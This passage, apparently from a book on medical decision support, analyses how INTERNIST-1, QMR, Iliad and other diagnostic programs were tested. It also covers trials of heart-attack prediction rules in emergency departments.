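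The program concluded that the patient had A only if A led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it was slightly more than the 80 points given to a finding that practically proves a disease. Here A leads by only 51 points, so the program asks more questions. When the lead was 46 to 89 points, it asked about findings highly specific to the leading disease.

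Suppose the program asks about an antibody that has an evoking strength of 4 for A and an import of 4, and that isn't listed in B's profile. A positive result adds 40 points to A and takes 20 from B, so the lead grows to 111 and the program concludes A. But if almost everyone with A has the antibody (frequency 5), a negative result takes 30 points from A and cuts the lead to 21. The program would then look for the questions that best separate the two diseases. If five or more diseases were this close to the leader, it would first try to rule some out.

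After diagnosing a disease, the program crossed off every finding that the disease could explain and started again with the rest, in this case the knee. It gave a bonus of 20 to 100 points to diseases linked to the one it had just diagnosed, since one illness often causes another. It stopped when only minor findings remained. It could not withdraw a diagnosis, even if later evidence contradicted it.

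INTERNIST-1 selected a diagnosis only by how far its score exceeded those of its competitors, so a disease that explained the patient's findings badly could still be selected if the others explained them worse.

### Twenty-five diagnoses out of 43

The test used the journal's "Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital", a series of clinicopathological conferences (CPCs). The builders gave the program only the findings that the expert discussing the case had known, and they did not change its disease profiles during the test. They compared its diagnoses with the already published diagnoses of the hospital's clinicians and the expert discussant.

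The 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses in total. A diagnosis counted as correct if the pathologists confirmed it or if everyone agreed that the patient had the condition. The program and the doctors could also offer a list of possibilities, but a list earned credit only if the right disease came first.

| Diagnoses | Program | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
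| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct, out of 43 | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Wrong and definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong but tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program made three fewer correct diagnoses than the clinicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It made ten fewer than the discussants, which probably isn't due to chance, although 19 patients are too few to measure the gap precisely.

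The discussants did better because they made more definite diagnoses. Those diagnoses were no more reliable than the others, with 29 of 40 correct, or 73%, compared with 74% for the clinicians and 77% for the program. The program more often left a question open or missed a disease.

INTERNIST-1's mistakes also overlapped with the doctors'. The clinicians, the discussant or both had missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses it missed. But it made seven correct diagnoses that the clinicians or the discussant had missed. That suggests the program might have helped some doctors, if they could have told its good suggestions from its bad ones.

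The comparison with the clinicians may overstate how well the program performs relative to them. A hospital has more reason to present a case that puzzled its staff than one they solved at once, and choosing cases that way lowers the staff's score. A program can match clinicians on such cases without matching them on their other patients.

The count of wrong diagnoses may also make INTERNIST-1 look better than it was. The builders published a transcript of the program working on one of the 1969 cases, in which they deliberately stopped it once it had found all the major diagnoses. On a ward, nobody would have known when to do that. If the program had continued, it would have tried to explain the patient's arthritis and pleurisy (inflammation around the lungs), and might have gotten them wrong. If the team stopped the program in the same way during the test, its 11 wrong diagnoses are an underestimate.

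### The 23 cases left out

The team had already used hundreds of cases, many from this series, to improve the program. It took its test cases from 1969 because it had not yet given the program any from that year. Before entering any findings, project members looked up the final diagnoses of the year's first 42 cases and rejected the 23 in which a major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge base, leaving 19.

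Miller and colleagues excluded cases involving a disease for which the program had no profile, reasoning that it could not name such a disease and the test would be unfair. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case had three major diagnoses, the chance that all three were covered was 0.75³, or about 42%, so they were not surprised to keep only 19 of the 42 cases.

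The exclusion makes sense for testing the program's reasoning, because including cases it couldn't solve would have mixed up poor reasoning with missing profiles, which were easier to fix. But a doctor with a puzzling patient can't know in advance whether the program covers the final diagnosis. For that doctor, it matters more that the program could have fully solved at most 19 of the 42 cases (45%), even with perfect reasoning.

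De Dombal's team in Leeds made the opposite choice and counted patients with unlisted diseases as errors. That lowered the Leeds program's score by only about three percentage points, because nearly every patient had a disease on its list. The same rule would have lowered INTERNIST-1's score much more. If the program had found 58% of the diagnoses it had profiles for, and had profiles for 70–75% of all the diagnoses, it would have found 41–44% overall. The clinicians' score on the excluded cases isn't known, but if it was still around 65%, the program would have trailed them by more than 20 percentage points instead of seven.

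Even that estimate may be generous. A missing disease leaves findings that the program has to account for in some other way, which could also have caused errors in its other diagnoses in the same case.

The exclusion probably also made the remaining cases simpler. Miller and colleagues wrote that the excluded diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the others, but the number of diagnoses per case also matters. With 75% coverage, a case with one major diagnosis had a 75% chance of staying in the test, while a case with five had only a 24% chance. The 19 remaining cases averaged 2.3 major diagnoses each, fewer than the three the team assumed in its estimate. The program did worst on patients with several interacting diseases.

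The test also couldn't show what the program did when the right disease was missing from its knowledge base. The program considered only a disease's lead over its competitors, so it would have presented a wrong disease as a definite diagnosis if that disease led by 90 points. McCarthy found the same kind of brittleness in MYCIN.

Filling the gaps would have been slow. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that reviewing the literature for one disease typically took two to four weeks of full-time work and covered 50 to 250 journal articles. If 500 profiles were 70–75% of what the program needed, roughly 170 to 210 were missing, and one person working at that pace would have needed about 7 to 17 years to add them.

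### What a published case leaves out

The builders were right to warn against using CPCs to validate a program for clinical use, partly because doctors have already done much of the diagnostic work by the time a case is published. In the published transcript, the patient is a woman over 55 with a swollen abdomen and jaundice. The user typed in 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent. These included results from a liver scan, tests for three types of antibody in the blood, and tests of the fluid from her abdomen for protein, white cells, amylase and cancer cells. Doctors don't order all of these tests for every patient. Someone had already suspected a liver disease, so the choice of tests was itself a clue to the diagnosis.

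With all this information, the program needed only a few more answers to conclude that she had chronic active hepatitis. Its builders commented that it had probably almost reached the diagnosis before asking anything. The case therefore hardly tested whether the program could choose what to ask or which tests to order. It couldn't have tested this properly anyway, because the only answers available were those in the published article. When the program asked about the patient's cholesterol, for example, the user had to reply that the result wasn't available.

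The writer of a case report also decides which details to include and how to describe them. An emergency doctor hears about symptoms that turn out to be irrelevant, misses some that matter and has to act before the test results come back. The people who translated the reports into the program's fixed vocabulary also had to use judgment. It is unclear from the published account whether they knew the final diagnoses, although project members had looked these up for every case beforehand.

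CPCs also leave out ordinary patients. Every patient in the series has a condition worth publishing, and almost all have a diagnosis that a pathologist could confirm. A program that suspected serious disease in every tired or feverish patient might do well on these cases but cause a lot of needless testing in a clinic.

The 1969 cases were new to the program, but it had been developed using the same type of case. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Jack Myers, the physician who led the project, describes working through dozens of CPCs aloud so that his colleague Harry Pople could turn his reasoning into a program. The project later used CPCs to test new disease profiles. Good results on CPCs were therefore weaker evidence of how the program would perform on other kinds of case.

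### Where the reasoning failed

Miller and colleagues sorted the program's errors into gaps in its knowledge and faults in its design. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program had diagnosed a disease, it treated every finding in that disease's profile as explained, and the profiles did not separate a disease's causes from its effects.

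In one case the patient had low potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, which is impaired brain function caused by liver failure. Low potassium can trigger hepatic encephalopathy, so it appeared in the program's profile of that condition. The program diagnosed the encephalopathy and crossed the low potassium off its list of findings to explain, when it should have looked for what had caused the low potassium.

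The program also couldn't reason about anatomy. In another case, something was pressing on the patient's stomach, and the program had no way to tell whether the pressure came from the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed liver cancer, but the patient had pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas.

INTERNIST-1 also could not take into account the order in which findings appeared, because the user entered them all as a single list. Miller gives the example of two patients with pain around the navel, pain in the lower right abdomen and a fever. In appendicitis, the pain starts around the navel and moves to the right within hours, and then the fever develops. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had the fever and the pain on the right for a long time before the pain around the navel began. The program's input for these two patients would differ only in the word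 "acute" or "chronic".

Two more errors occurred because the program didn't recognize severity. It also counted related evidence twice, as the Leeds program did. Bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, usually shows up in the urine when one form of it is high in the blood. Each of these findings added 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, although the second provided little new information. The builders thought this biased the program towards the most common explanation for a group of findings.

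A doctor couldn't easily catch such mistakes, because the program couldn't explain its reasoning. It could list the findings a disease accounted for, but it couldn't show how the disease had produced them.

These faults were hard to fix within the original design. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 opinion piece in the journal that had published the evaluation, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits argued that programs which matched findings to disease profiles often performed impressively but had weaknesses that ruled them out as consultants. Besides having problems with time and severity, such programs couldn't recognize how one disease changes the appearance of another or how earlier treatment alters an illness. The three wrote that few programs, if any, had an active role in advising doctors.

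They put their hopes in programs that reasoned from the causes of disease, but acknowledged that these were often too slow even on fast computers. The Pittsburgh group's first program, in the early 1970s, had reasoned from causes, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Pople returned to the idea with a successor, CADUCEUS, but it needed much more detailed disease profiles. Medical articles rarely described the timing or severity of symptoms consistently, and Myers, who had already spent about ten years on the existing profiles, decided that he couldn't build the new ones in his lifetime.

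### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

In the mid-1980s Miller and Myers developed a new version of INTERNIST-1, called Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which kept the disease profiles but used them differently. QMR ran on a personal computer, whereas INTERNIST-1 had required an account on a research computer at Stanford and typically took 60 to 90 minutes per case.

A doctor using INTERNIST-1 entered everything known about the patient and waited for the answer. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that this ambitious "Greek Oracle" approach was one reason doctors had not widely accepted such programs. Miller later explained that most clinicians keep some of their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. They usually need help with a specific question, and can judge the answer using what they know about the patient.

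QMR could list the diseases that most resembled gout, or the findings that would best confirm suspected lupus. A doctor could enter a diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings supported it, which expected findings were absent and what to check next. Schwartz and colleagues had similarly argued for programs that critique a doctor's plan, a task they considered far easier than producing a plan from scratch.

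The doctor could also enter a few findings and get a list of possible causes. Fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anemia produced 135 ranked possibilities, starting with an infection of the heart's lining. That is more than anyone can investigate, and Schwartz and colleagues thought such long lists were useful mainly as a checklist for anything the doctor had overlooked.

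This change also affects how to test the program. If the doctor makes the diagnosis, the program's own score on written cases matters less than how well doctors do with its help. Miller called tests with artificial cases or settings "in vitro", and thought they were appropriate early on because they don't expose patients to an unproven program. But he argued that a mature program also needs "in vivo" tests, in which clinicians use it during real care. Only these tests can show whether the program is too clumsy for a busy doctor, or whether its advice is worth the time.

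### QMR as a consultant on the wards

In the late 1980s the QMR team tried the program as a consultation service for doctors in training at a university hospital. Over eight weeks they collected 31 suitable cases and recorded the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses before and after each consultation.

The consultation added a diagnosis to the list in 14 cases, reordered it in another seven and ruled out a diagnosis in eight. The doctors rated the consultation helpful for managing the patient in 81% of cases, and educational in the same proportion.

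This was closer to a test of aided performance than anything the team had done with INTERNIST-1, since doctors used the advice for real patients. It shows that the advice influenced the doctors' lists of diagnoses, but not that it improved them, because the reported results don't include how many of the added diagnoses were correct or how many of the rejected ones were wrong. There was no comparison group, so some of the changes could have come from thinking about the case again.

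The effect on testing is a reason for caution, because after the consultation the doctors planned an extra laboratory test in ten cases and dropped one in only one case. Extra tests are worthwhile if they uncover a disease the doctors would have missed, but if the new suggestions were mostly wrong, the service would have added expense and false alarms. By 1992 researchers were setting up a randomised trial of whether QMR affected the length of hospital stays, the number of tests and the total charges, but Miller's history of the project doesn't report any results.

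QMR reached the market. Fred Masarie left the university in 1990 to form a company to sell it, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation later bought the company. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, accepted that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but thought that repeating this misled people about how far the technology had come.

Sales of QMR eventually faltered, and Miller suspects that poor training caused this. At meetings of the American College of Physicians, his team found that even very capable doctors couldn't use QMR productively after an hour-long lecture and demonstration, because they misunderstood what it could and couldn't do. Those who became regular users had first sat down with an experienced colleague and worked on problems of their own. Better training might have helped, but a tool that requires one-on-one teaching also has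 to be useful often enough to justify the effort, and most doctors don't see a baffling case every day.

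## Four commercial programs and the doctors who consulted them

By the early 1990s doctors could buy several diagnostic programs for internal medicine, but there was little evidence on how well these worked. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner, Webster and colleagues tested four of them on the same cases: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' theorem, as the Leeds program had, while Dxplain and QMR scored each disease by the strength of its links with the patient's findings.

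That test measured the programs on their own. Five years later, another team tested doctors and medical students before and after they consulted Iliad or QMR. The team found a small improvement and a surprising number of new mistakes.

### Four programs on 105 cases

Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 real cases that were hard to diagnose. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case, and the experts, as a group, did the same.

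The four programs listed the right diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. Depending on the program, the experts considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant, which would be about four to seven in a list of 20.

On average, each program suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts thought reasonable. But each also added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered and later judged relevant. The experts had written the cases, so these additions were presumably sensible possibilities rather than the right answer. Still, a program that can add to the ideas of ten specialists could probably help a doctor working alone.

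The range of 52% to 71% isn't directly comparable to INTERNIST-1's 58% in 1982, because the two tests counted different things. INTERNIST-1 got credit only for putting the right disease first, on cases chosen to fit its knowledge base. The 1994 figures include all 105 cases, and the right disease could appear anywhere on the list. The experts' lists were a standard for judging the programs, not a competing set of answers, so the results don't show how other doctors would have done on the same cases.

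In an editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kassirer gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, but their trial did not test whether physicians could do that.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

No program outscored the others on every measure. In *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1996), Berner, Jackson and Algina reused the 105 cases to compare the programs on seven scores. These included whether the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the program's list, whether it was in the top ten, how many of the program's suggestions were relevant, and how much of the experts' list the program covered.

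Which of two programs scores higher can depend on the measure. Suppose the experts think eight diagnoses are reasonable. Program X lists five diagnoses, three of them among the experts' eight. Program Y lists 20, including six of the eight. X scores higher on relevance, with 60% against 30%, but Y covers 75% of the experts' list and X only 38%. If Y has the right diagnosis in 14th place and X doesn't list it, Y also scores higher on whether the diagnosis appears at all, but the two tie if only the top ten count.

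The 1996 analysis found that whether a program produced the right diagnosis for a case was unrelated to the number of diagnoses it suggested. One possible reason is that vague symptoms produce long lists and are also hard to diagnose, which could offset the advantage of suggesting more diagnoses.

All four programs were more likely to list the right diagnosis when their knowledge base included the disease. Other relationships varied by program, including how often a correct diagnosis that made the list also ranked in the top ten, so a stricter cut-off would have affected some programs more than others.

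The best program therefore depends on what a doctor wants it for. A doctor choosing the next few tests needs a short list with the right disease near the top, while one checking for an overlooked disease can accept a longer list if they have time to read it.

### Translating patients into the program's vocabulary

For the 1994 test, the investigators entered the cases into each program using the vocabulary its developer had supplied. Each program received findings in a form it could use, so the four programs didn't receive identical information.

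QMR's vocabulary eventually contained about 5,000 findings. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis that Miller reprinted lists an enlarged liver as slight, moderate or massive, and includes weight loss only if it exceeds 10 percent. If a case summary mentions only "an enlarged liver", whoever enters it has to guess the size or leave the finding out. Another program might have a term that fits better. A difference between two programs' scores could therefore come from their reasoning, the diseases they covered or how well their terms matched the experts' summaries.

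A doctor who consults such a program also has to do this translation, probably with less practice. In a pilot study, *Effects of a Decision Support System on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Users* (1996), 16 doctors and students entered cases into Iliad themselves. Iliad's list contained the right diagnosis in 38% of cases, compared with 52% for the weakest program in 1994. But the cases were different, and the investigators had deliberately left out definitive findings, so poor data entry may explain little of the gap. Iliad did no better with experienced users than with students, although 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

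### Doctors before and after a consultation

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, pointed out that most studies had focused on the computer's accuracy and had not had clinicians use it directly. They and their colleagues recruited 216 people at three academic medical centers that had not helped develop Iliad or QMR. The participants were split equally among internal medicine faculty, senior residents and fourth-year medical students.

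Each participant trained on one of the two programs and then worked through nine of the 36 difficult cases the team had prepared from actual patients. For each case, participants listed their diagnoses in order, consulted the program, and then made a new list. The team lost one person's data, which left 1,935 consultations. The table shows whether the right diagnosis was on the participant's list.

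| | On the list after | Not on the list after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list before | 647 | 117 | 764 (39.5%) |
| Not on the list before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 (60.5%) |
| Total | 879 (45.4%) | 1,056 (54.6%) | 1,935 |

The overall gain of 5.9 percentage points is the net of gains and losses. After a consultation, participants added the right diagnosis in 232 cases, about a fifth of those in which they had missed it, and dropped it in 117, about 15% of those in which they already had it.

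Dropping a diagnosis from a list is less serious than abandoning it as the final answer. When the list is short, as in the 1996 pilot, which allowed no more than six diagnoses, a doctor may remove a reasonable one to make room for another. But a doctor who no longer lists the right disease is unlikely to order the test that would confirm it.

No control group looked at each case twice without a program, so some of the gains and losses could have come from thinking about the case again.

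The difference between the two programs is better evidence that the advice itself had an effect, since users of both got a second look. Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list and measured the improvement with Cohen's *d*, which divides the change in the average score by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. QMR's effect was 0.45 and Iliad's was 0.20, even though Iliad had the larger knowledge base, covering 920 diseases to QMR's 623.

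### Students gained the most

The students' quality scores improved more than those of residents and faculty, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial of diagnostic advice for family doctors, gives the combined accuracy of the residents and faculty as 46.4% before the consultation and 50.8% after it. Together with the totals for all participants, these figures imply that the students improved from roughly 26% to 35%.

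Students gained about 9 percentage points when they used a program, compared with 4.4 for the doctors. Part of the difference arose because students started with more missed diagnoses to recover and fewer correct ones to lose. Even with a program, they did worse than residents and faculty had done without one. Friedman and colleagues saw a possible role for such programs in education.

### Why a program's own score doesn't determine how well it helps

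The number of right answers doctors give with a program equals the number they give without it, plus those they gain by using it, minus those they lose. The program's own score doesn't show how many they gain or lose.

Suppose a doctor working alone would correctly diagnose 40 of 100 patients. The doctor can consult program A, which correctly diagnoses 60 of them, or program B, which correctly diagnoses 46. To keep the arithmetic simple, each program gives one diagnosis per patient, and the doctor either keeps their own or switches to the program's.

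| Patients out of 100 | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and program both right | 38 | 10 |
| Only the program right | 22 | 36 |
| Only the doctor right | 2 | 30 |
| Neither right | 38 | 24 |
| **Program's own score** | **60** | **46** |
| Score if the doctor never switches | 40 | 40 |
| Score if the doctor always switches | 60 | 46 |
| Score if the doctor chooses at random | 50 | 43 |
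| Score if the doctor always recognizes the right answer | 62 | 76 |

Program A mostly makes mistakes that the doctor would also make, so even a doctor who always knew when to accept its advice could reach only 62. Program B scores 14 points lower by itself, but it is often right where the doctor is wrong, so the same perfect judgment would bring the doctor to 76.

A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad would do better with A. Choosing at random between their own diagnosis and B's would add 18 right answers and lose 15, a net gain of three. Doing the same with A would add 11 and lose one, a net gain of ten. B's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the doctor's judgment, while A's depends more on the doctor's willingness to follow its advice.

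Real consultations are messier, because the doctor and the program both list possible diagnoses, and a suggestion can prompt the doctor to think of a disease that neither had named. Assuming perfect judgment is also unrealistic, since a doctor who missed a diagnosis may not recognize it when a program suggests it.

A more recent trial, *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system*, scored a program called Ada on its own, medical students using it, and medical students working without it. The 102 students diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease. In one case, students with Ada put the right diagnosis first 47% of the time, compared with 37% for students without it and 29% for Ada alone. In another, Ada put the right diagnosis first only 4% of the time, and students scored 20% with it and 35% without it. The trial found no significant benefit overall, so these differences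 may be due to chance, but they show why a single comparison between a program and its users can mislead.

### What doctors did with the suggestions

*Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) found some evidence that doctors could pick out good advice. In the study, 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, used QMR to help diagnose written cases. They did better on cases for which QMR could provide better information, and were more likely to choose the right diagnosis when QMR displayed it. Irrelevant suggestions didn't stop them from using helpful ones. But every physician had the program, so the study couldn't measure how much it improved their diagnoses.

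Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) reported less encouraging results in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system*. They gave 70 residents two to four hours of training on QMR and two months of access to it. Each resident then worked through four difficult cases, first alone and then with QMR. The investigators had chosen cases in which QMR, used as well as possible, would rank the right diagnosis in its top 20.

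The residents tended to stick to their initial diagnoses. When they changed their lists, the changes were related to whether QMR's first ten diagnoses included the correct one. That makes the top-ten score more relevant to doctors' performance with the program than a count of correct diagnoses anywhere on its list.

The residents who already had the right diagnosis in mind were also more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. A doctor who doesn't suspect a disease may leave out the findings that point to it. The program then tends to fail in the same cases as its user, as program A does in the table. Tests in which investigators enter the data can't detect this overlap.

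In over 70% of cases in the 1996 pilot, Iliad's output did not change where doctors ranked the right diagnosis. In both that study and the later trials of QMR, doctors had to commit to a list of diagnoses before seeing any advice, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* tested the timing of advice with 297 family doctors, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before gathering further information. Others gave a diagnosis first and then saw which alternatives they still couldn't rule out. The early list improved accuracy by 6 percentage points compared with no advice, while the late one brought no clear improvement. The results overlap enough that the difference between early and late advice could be chance. If timing does matter, a program might help more than the usual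 studies show, because they ask doctors for a diagnosis before they consult it and again afterward.

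## A heart attack rule that worked in new hospitals but did not change decisions

The Leeds program was often less accurate in other hospitals, so doctors who ignored it there may have been ignoring poor advice. A rule for spotting heart attacks, which American researchers developed in the 1980s, worked better in new hospitals. It did about as well as doctors on thousands of patients at six hospitals, most of which had played no part in building it. But when one hospital gave its doctors the rule's advice, they admitted just as many patients as they did without it.

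The rule was for emergency department doctors deciding whether to send patients with chest pain to a coronary care unit, where staff monitor the heart continuously and can treat dangerous rhythms at once. Missing a heart attack can be fatal, so doctors tended to admit patients when in doubt. Hagen (1997) noted in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* that over half of the patients American hospitals admitted with chest pain did not have acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

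### Sorting patients into 14 groups

*A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (Goldman, Cook and colleagues, 1988) built a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, from the records of 1,379 patients at two hospitals. The method, recursive partitioning, searches for the question that best separates patients who had heart attacks from those who didn't, then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups, and so on.

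According to Medical Algorithms' *Protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department*, the tree starts with the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The doctor checks whether at least two of its leads show either of two signs of heart damage that aren't known to be old. If they do, the patient goes straight into a group in which 75% were having a heart attack. Otherwise, the doctor moves on to more questions, such as whether the pain is stabbing or whether pressing on the chest reproduces it.

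The tree sorts patients into 14 groups, listed by the medical reference service Skyscape. The six groups assigned to coronary care had heart attack rates of 11% to 75%, and the other eight had rates of 1% to 8%. Every group had some risk, so someone had to choose a cut-off, which was about 7%. By Hall and Round's formula for treatment thresholds, that cut-off is reasonable if the benefit of admitting a patient with a heart attack is about 13 times the harm of admitting a patient without one.

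A tree also avoids the double counting that affected the Leeds program. Each question applies only to patients who gave particular answers to the earlier ones, so a symptom that adds no information about those patients doesn't change their risk.

### Six hospitals, 4,770 patients

Goldman's group then tested the finished rule on 4,770 new patients at two university and four community hospitals. Doctors made their usual decisions, and the researchers compared these with those the rule would have produced.

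| | Rule | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a heart attack assigned to coronary care (sensitivity) | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Patients without a heart attack kept out of coronary care (specificity) | 74% | 71% |

The rule's developers had used only two hospitals to build it, so at least four of the six in the test must have been new. This makes the test much stronger evidence of accuracy in new places than the 1971 Leeds result, which was more impressive but came from the program's home hospital. The test covered both community and university hospitals. The developers ran it themselves, so it was not fully independent.

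The rule's advantage was small. It detected almost exactly the same share of heart attacks as the doctors did. Of every 100 patients without a heart attack, the doctors sent 29 to coronary care and the rule would have sent 26. Goldman and colleagues calculated that following the rule would have cut these unnecessary admissions by 11.5%, without keeping out patients who later needed intensive care for complications.

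The scoring may also have been slightly unfair to the doctors. The researchers judged them on where they sent each patient, and doctors have good reasons other than a heart attack to use a coronary care bed. One is unstable angina, a form of ischemia that can lead to a heart attack. Lau, Ioannidis and Balk (2001) noted in *Evaluation of Technologies for Identifying Acute Cardiac Ischemia in Emergency Departments* that Goldman's rule wasn't designed to detect unstable angina. Sending such a patient to coronary care would have lowered a doctor's specificity score, even though it may have been the right decision.

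Goldman and colleagues concluded that decisions based on the rule would have been as effective as the doctors' own, and cheaper. They warned against using it to override careful judgment, and wrote that only further study could show whether doctors would do better with its help.

### Risk estimates on stickers

Thomas Lee, who co-wrote the 1988 study, led a trial at an urban teaching hospital that gave doctors risk estimates and recommendations about where to send each patient (Lee, Pearson, Johnson et al., 1995). Each 14-week cycle had five weeks with this advice and five weeks without it, with a two-week break after each period. The trial ran for six cycles and included 1,921 patients.

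Doctors received the advice on flowsheets and stickers while evaluating the patient in the emergency department. If the patient stayed in the hospital, doctors received it again every day before morning rounds. Nobody from the research team discussed it with them.

| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to the hospital | 52% | 51% |
| Admitted to coronary care | 10% | 10% |
| Average stay | 4.9 days | 4.9 days |
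| Average cost | $7,822 | $7,955 |

The advice made no detectable difference even for low-risk patients, whom doctors could most easily have sent home. Lee and colleagues concluded that information alone, without direct human contact, had not affected care at this hospital. They thought this approach might work better elsewhere or for other conditions, but recommended trying other ways to influence doctors.

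This explanation is plausible. *Failure of a chest pain clinical policy to modify physician evaluation* (Lewis, Lasater and Ruoff, 1995) found that circulating a professional body's policy on chest pain did not significantly change what emergency doctors in one metropolitan area did.

But the trial was probably too small to detect the reduction in coronary care Goldman's group had projected. Cutting a 10% coronary care rate by 11.5% would lower it by little more than 1 percentage point. If about half of the 1,921 patients came in the weeks with advice, chance could have moved the difference by almost 3 points in either direction. The trial is therefore good evidence only against a large effect.

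Doctors also had less room to improve by the time of Lee's trial. In the 1988 study, doctors sent 29% of patients *without* heart attacks to coronary care, and the rule would have sent 26%. In Lee's trial, doctors sent only 10% of all patients there. If the advice still used the old cut-off, following it might have filled more coronary care beds. At least at this hospital, practice had changed by much more than the rule's three-point advantage over doctors in the mid-1980s.

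### A probability printed on the ECG

A larger trial of a different tool had more encouraging results. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (Selker et al., 1998) studied 10,689 patients at ten hospitals. The tool used symptoms and the ECG to calculate the probability that a patient had acute ischemia, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina. The hospitals' ECG machines printed this probability at the top of the recording one month and left it off the next.

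The published abstract gives results for particular groups of patients, doctors and hospitals. In the table, "telemetry" means beds where staff monitor heart rhythm remotely, a less intensive alternative to coronary care. Each entry gives the figure without the printed probability, then with it.

| Group | Coronary care | Telemetry | Sent home | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ischemia, hospitals with large coronary care units and small telemetry units | 15% → 12% | – | 49% → 52% | 0.09 |
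| No ischemia, unsupervised residents at all hospitals | 14% → 10% | 39% → 31% | 45% → 56% | 0.008 |
| Stable angina, hospitals with large coronary care units | 26% → 13% | – | 20% → 22% | 0.02 |
| Stable angina, hospitals with large telemetry units | – | 68% → 59% | 10% → 21% | 0.02 |

The tool did not appear to make care less safe. Among patients who did have a heart attack or unstable angina, doctors admitted 96% to coronary care or telemetry with or without the tool.

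The strongest result is for unsupervised residents, who are doctors still in training. With the printed probability, they sent home 11 more of every 100 patients who didn't have ischemia. The first row covers a broader group of doctors, and its changes are small enough to be chance. Subgroup results also need caution, because a trial that examines several subgroups is more likely to find a difference in one by chance. Selker's group wrote that the effects had varied as expected with bed capacity and supervision, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

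The researchers estimated that widespread use could prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary hospitalizations a year in the United States. About 6 million people a year came to emergency departments with such symptoms, so even this hopeful estimate amounts to about one patient in 30.

### Why the two trials may have differed

Selker's tool put its advice on a page the doctor had to read anyway, while Lee's doctors got theirs on extra sheets of paper. PUFF and ONCOCIN had also succeeded by fitting into existing work. Timing is less likely to explain the different results, since both groups of doctors had the advice while the patient was still in the emergency department.

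The two tools also predicted different things. A doctor who learned from Goldman's rule that a heart attack was unlikely still had to worry about unstable angina, and could sensibly admit the patient anyway. A low probability from Selker's tool meant that both conditions were unlikely.

In Selker's 1998 trial, unsupervised residents benefited most clearly, much as students had gained the most from Iliad and QMR. Lee's published summary doesn't report results for inexperienced doctors separately, so a similar benefit could have gone unnoticed. Selker's trial also had more than five times as many patients. Lee's results are compatible with a 3-point fall in hospital admissions, similar to the change in the first row of the table. The two trials therefore don't necessarily conflict, and comparing them can't establish that printing the advice on the ECG made the difference.

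A later trial suggests that it isn't enough. Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues (2006), in *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals*, tested Selker's tool on 1,861 patients in rural Colorado and found no significant change. Among patients without acute ischemia, doctors sent home 53% without the tool and 51% with it. The newer machines printed two reports, and doctors sometimes never saw the one that included the probability. Staff could also bypass the calculation. But this trial, like Lee's, was too small to reliably detect a change of 2 or 3 percentage points.

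### Advice that rarely changes a decision

Doctors may also ignore an accurate tool because its results seldom surprise them. *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* (Corey and Merenstein, 1987) tested the forerunner of Selker's tool at a community hospital in Pittsburgh. Its probabilities matched the actual rates of ischemia well. During a randomised phase, while researchers were present, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients. After the researchers withdrew and left the forms in a dispenser, doctors used the tool for two of the next 71 eligible patients, although it took a minute at most.

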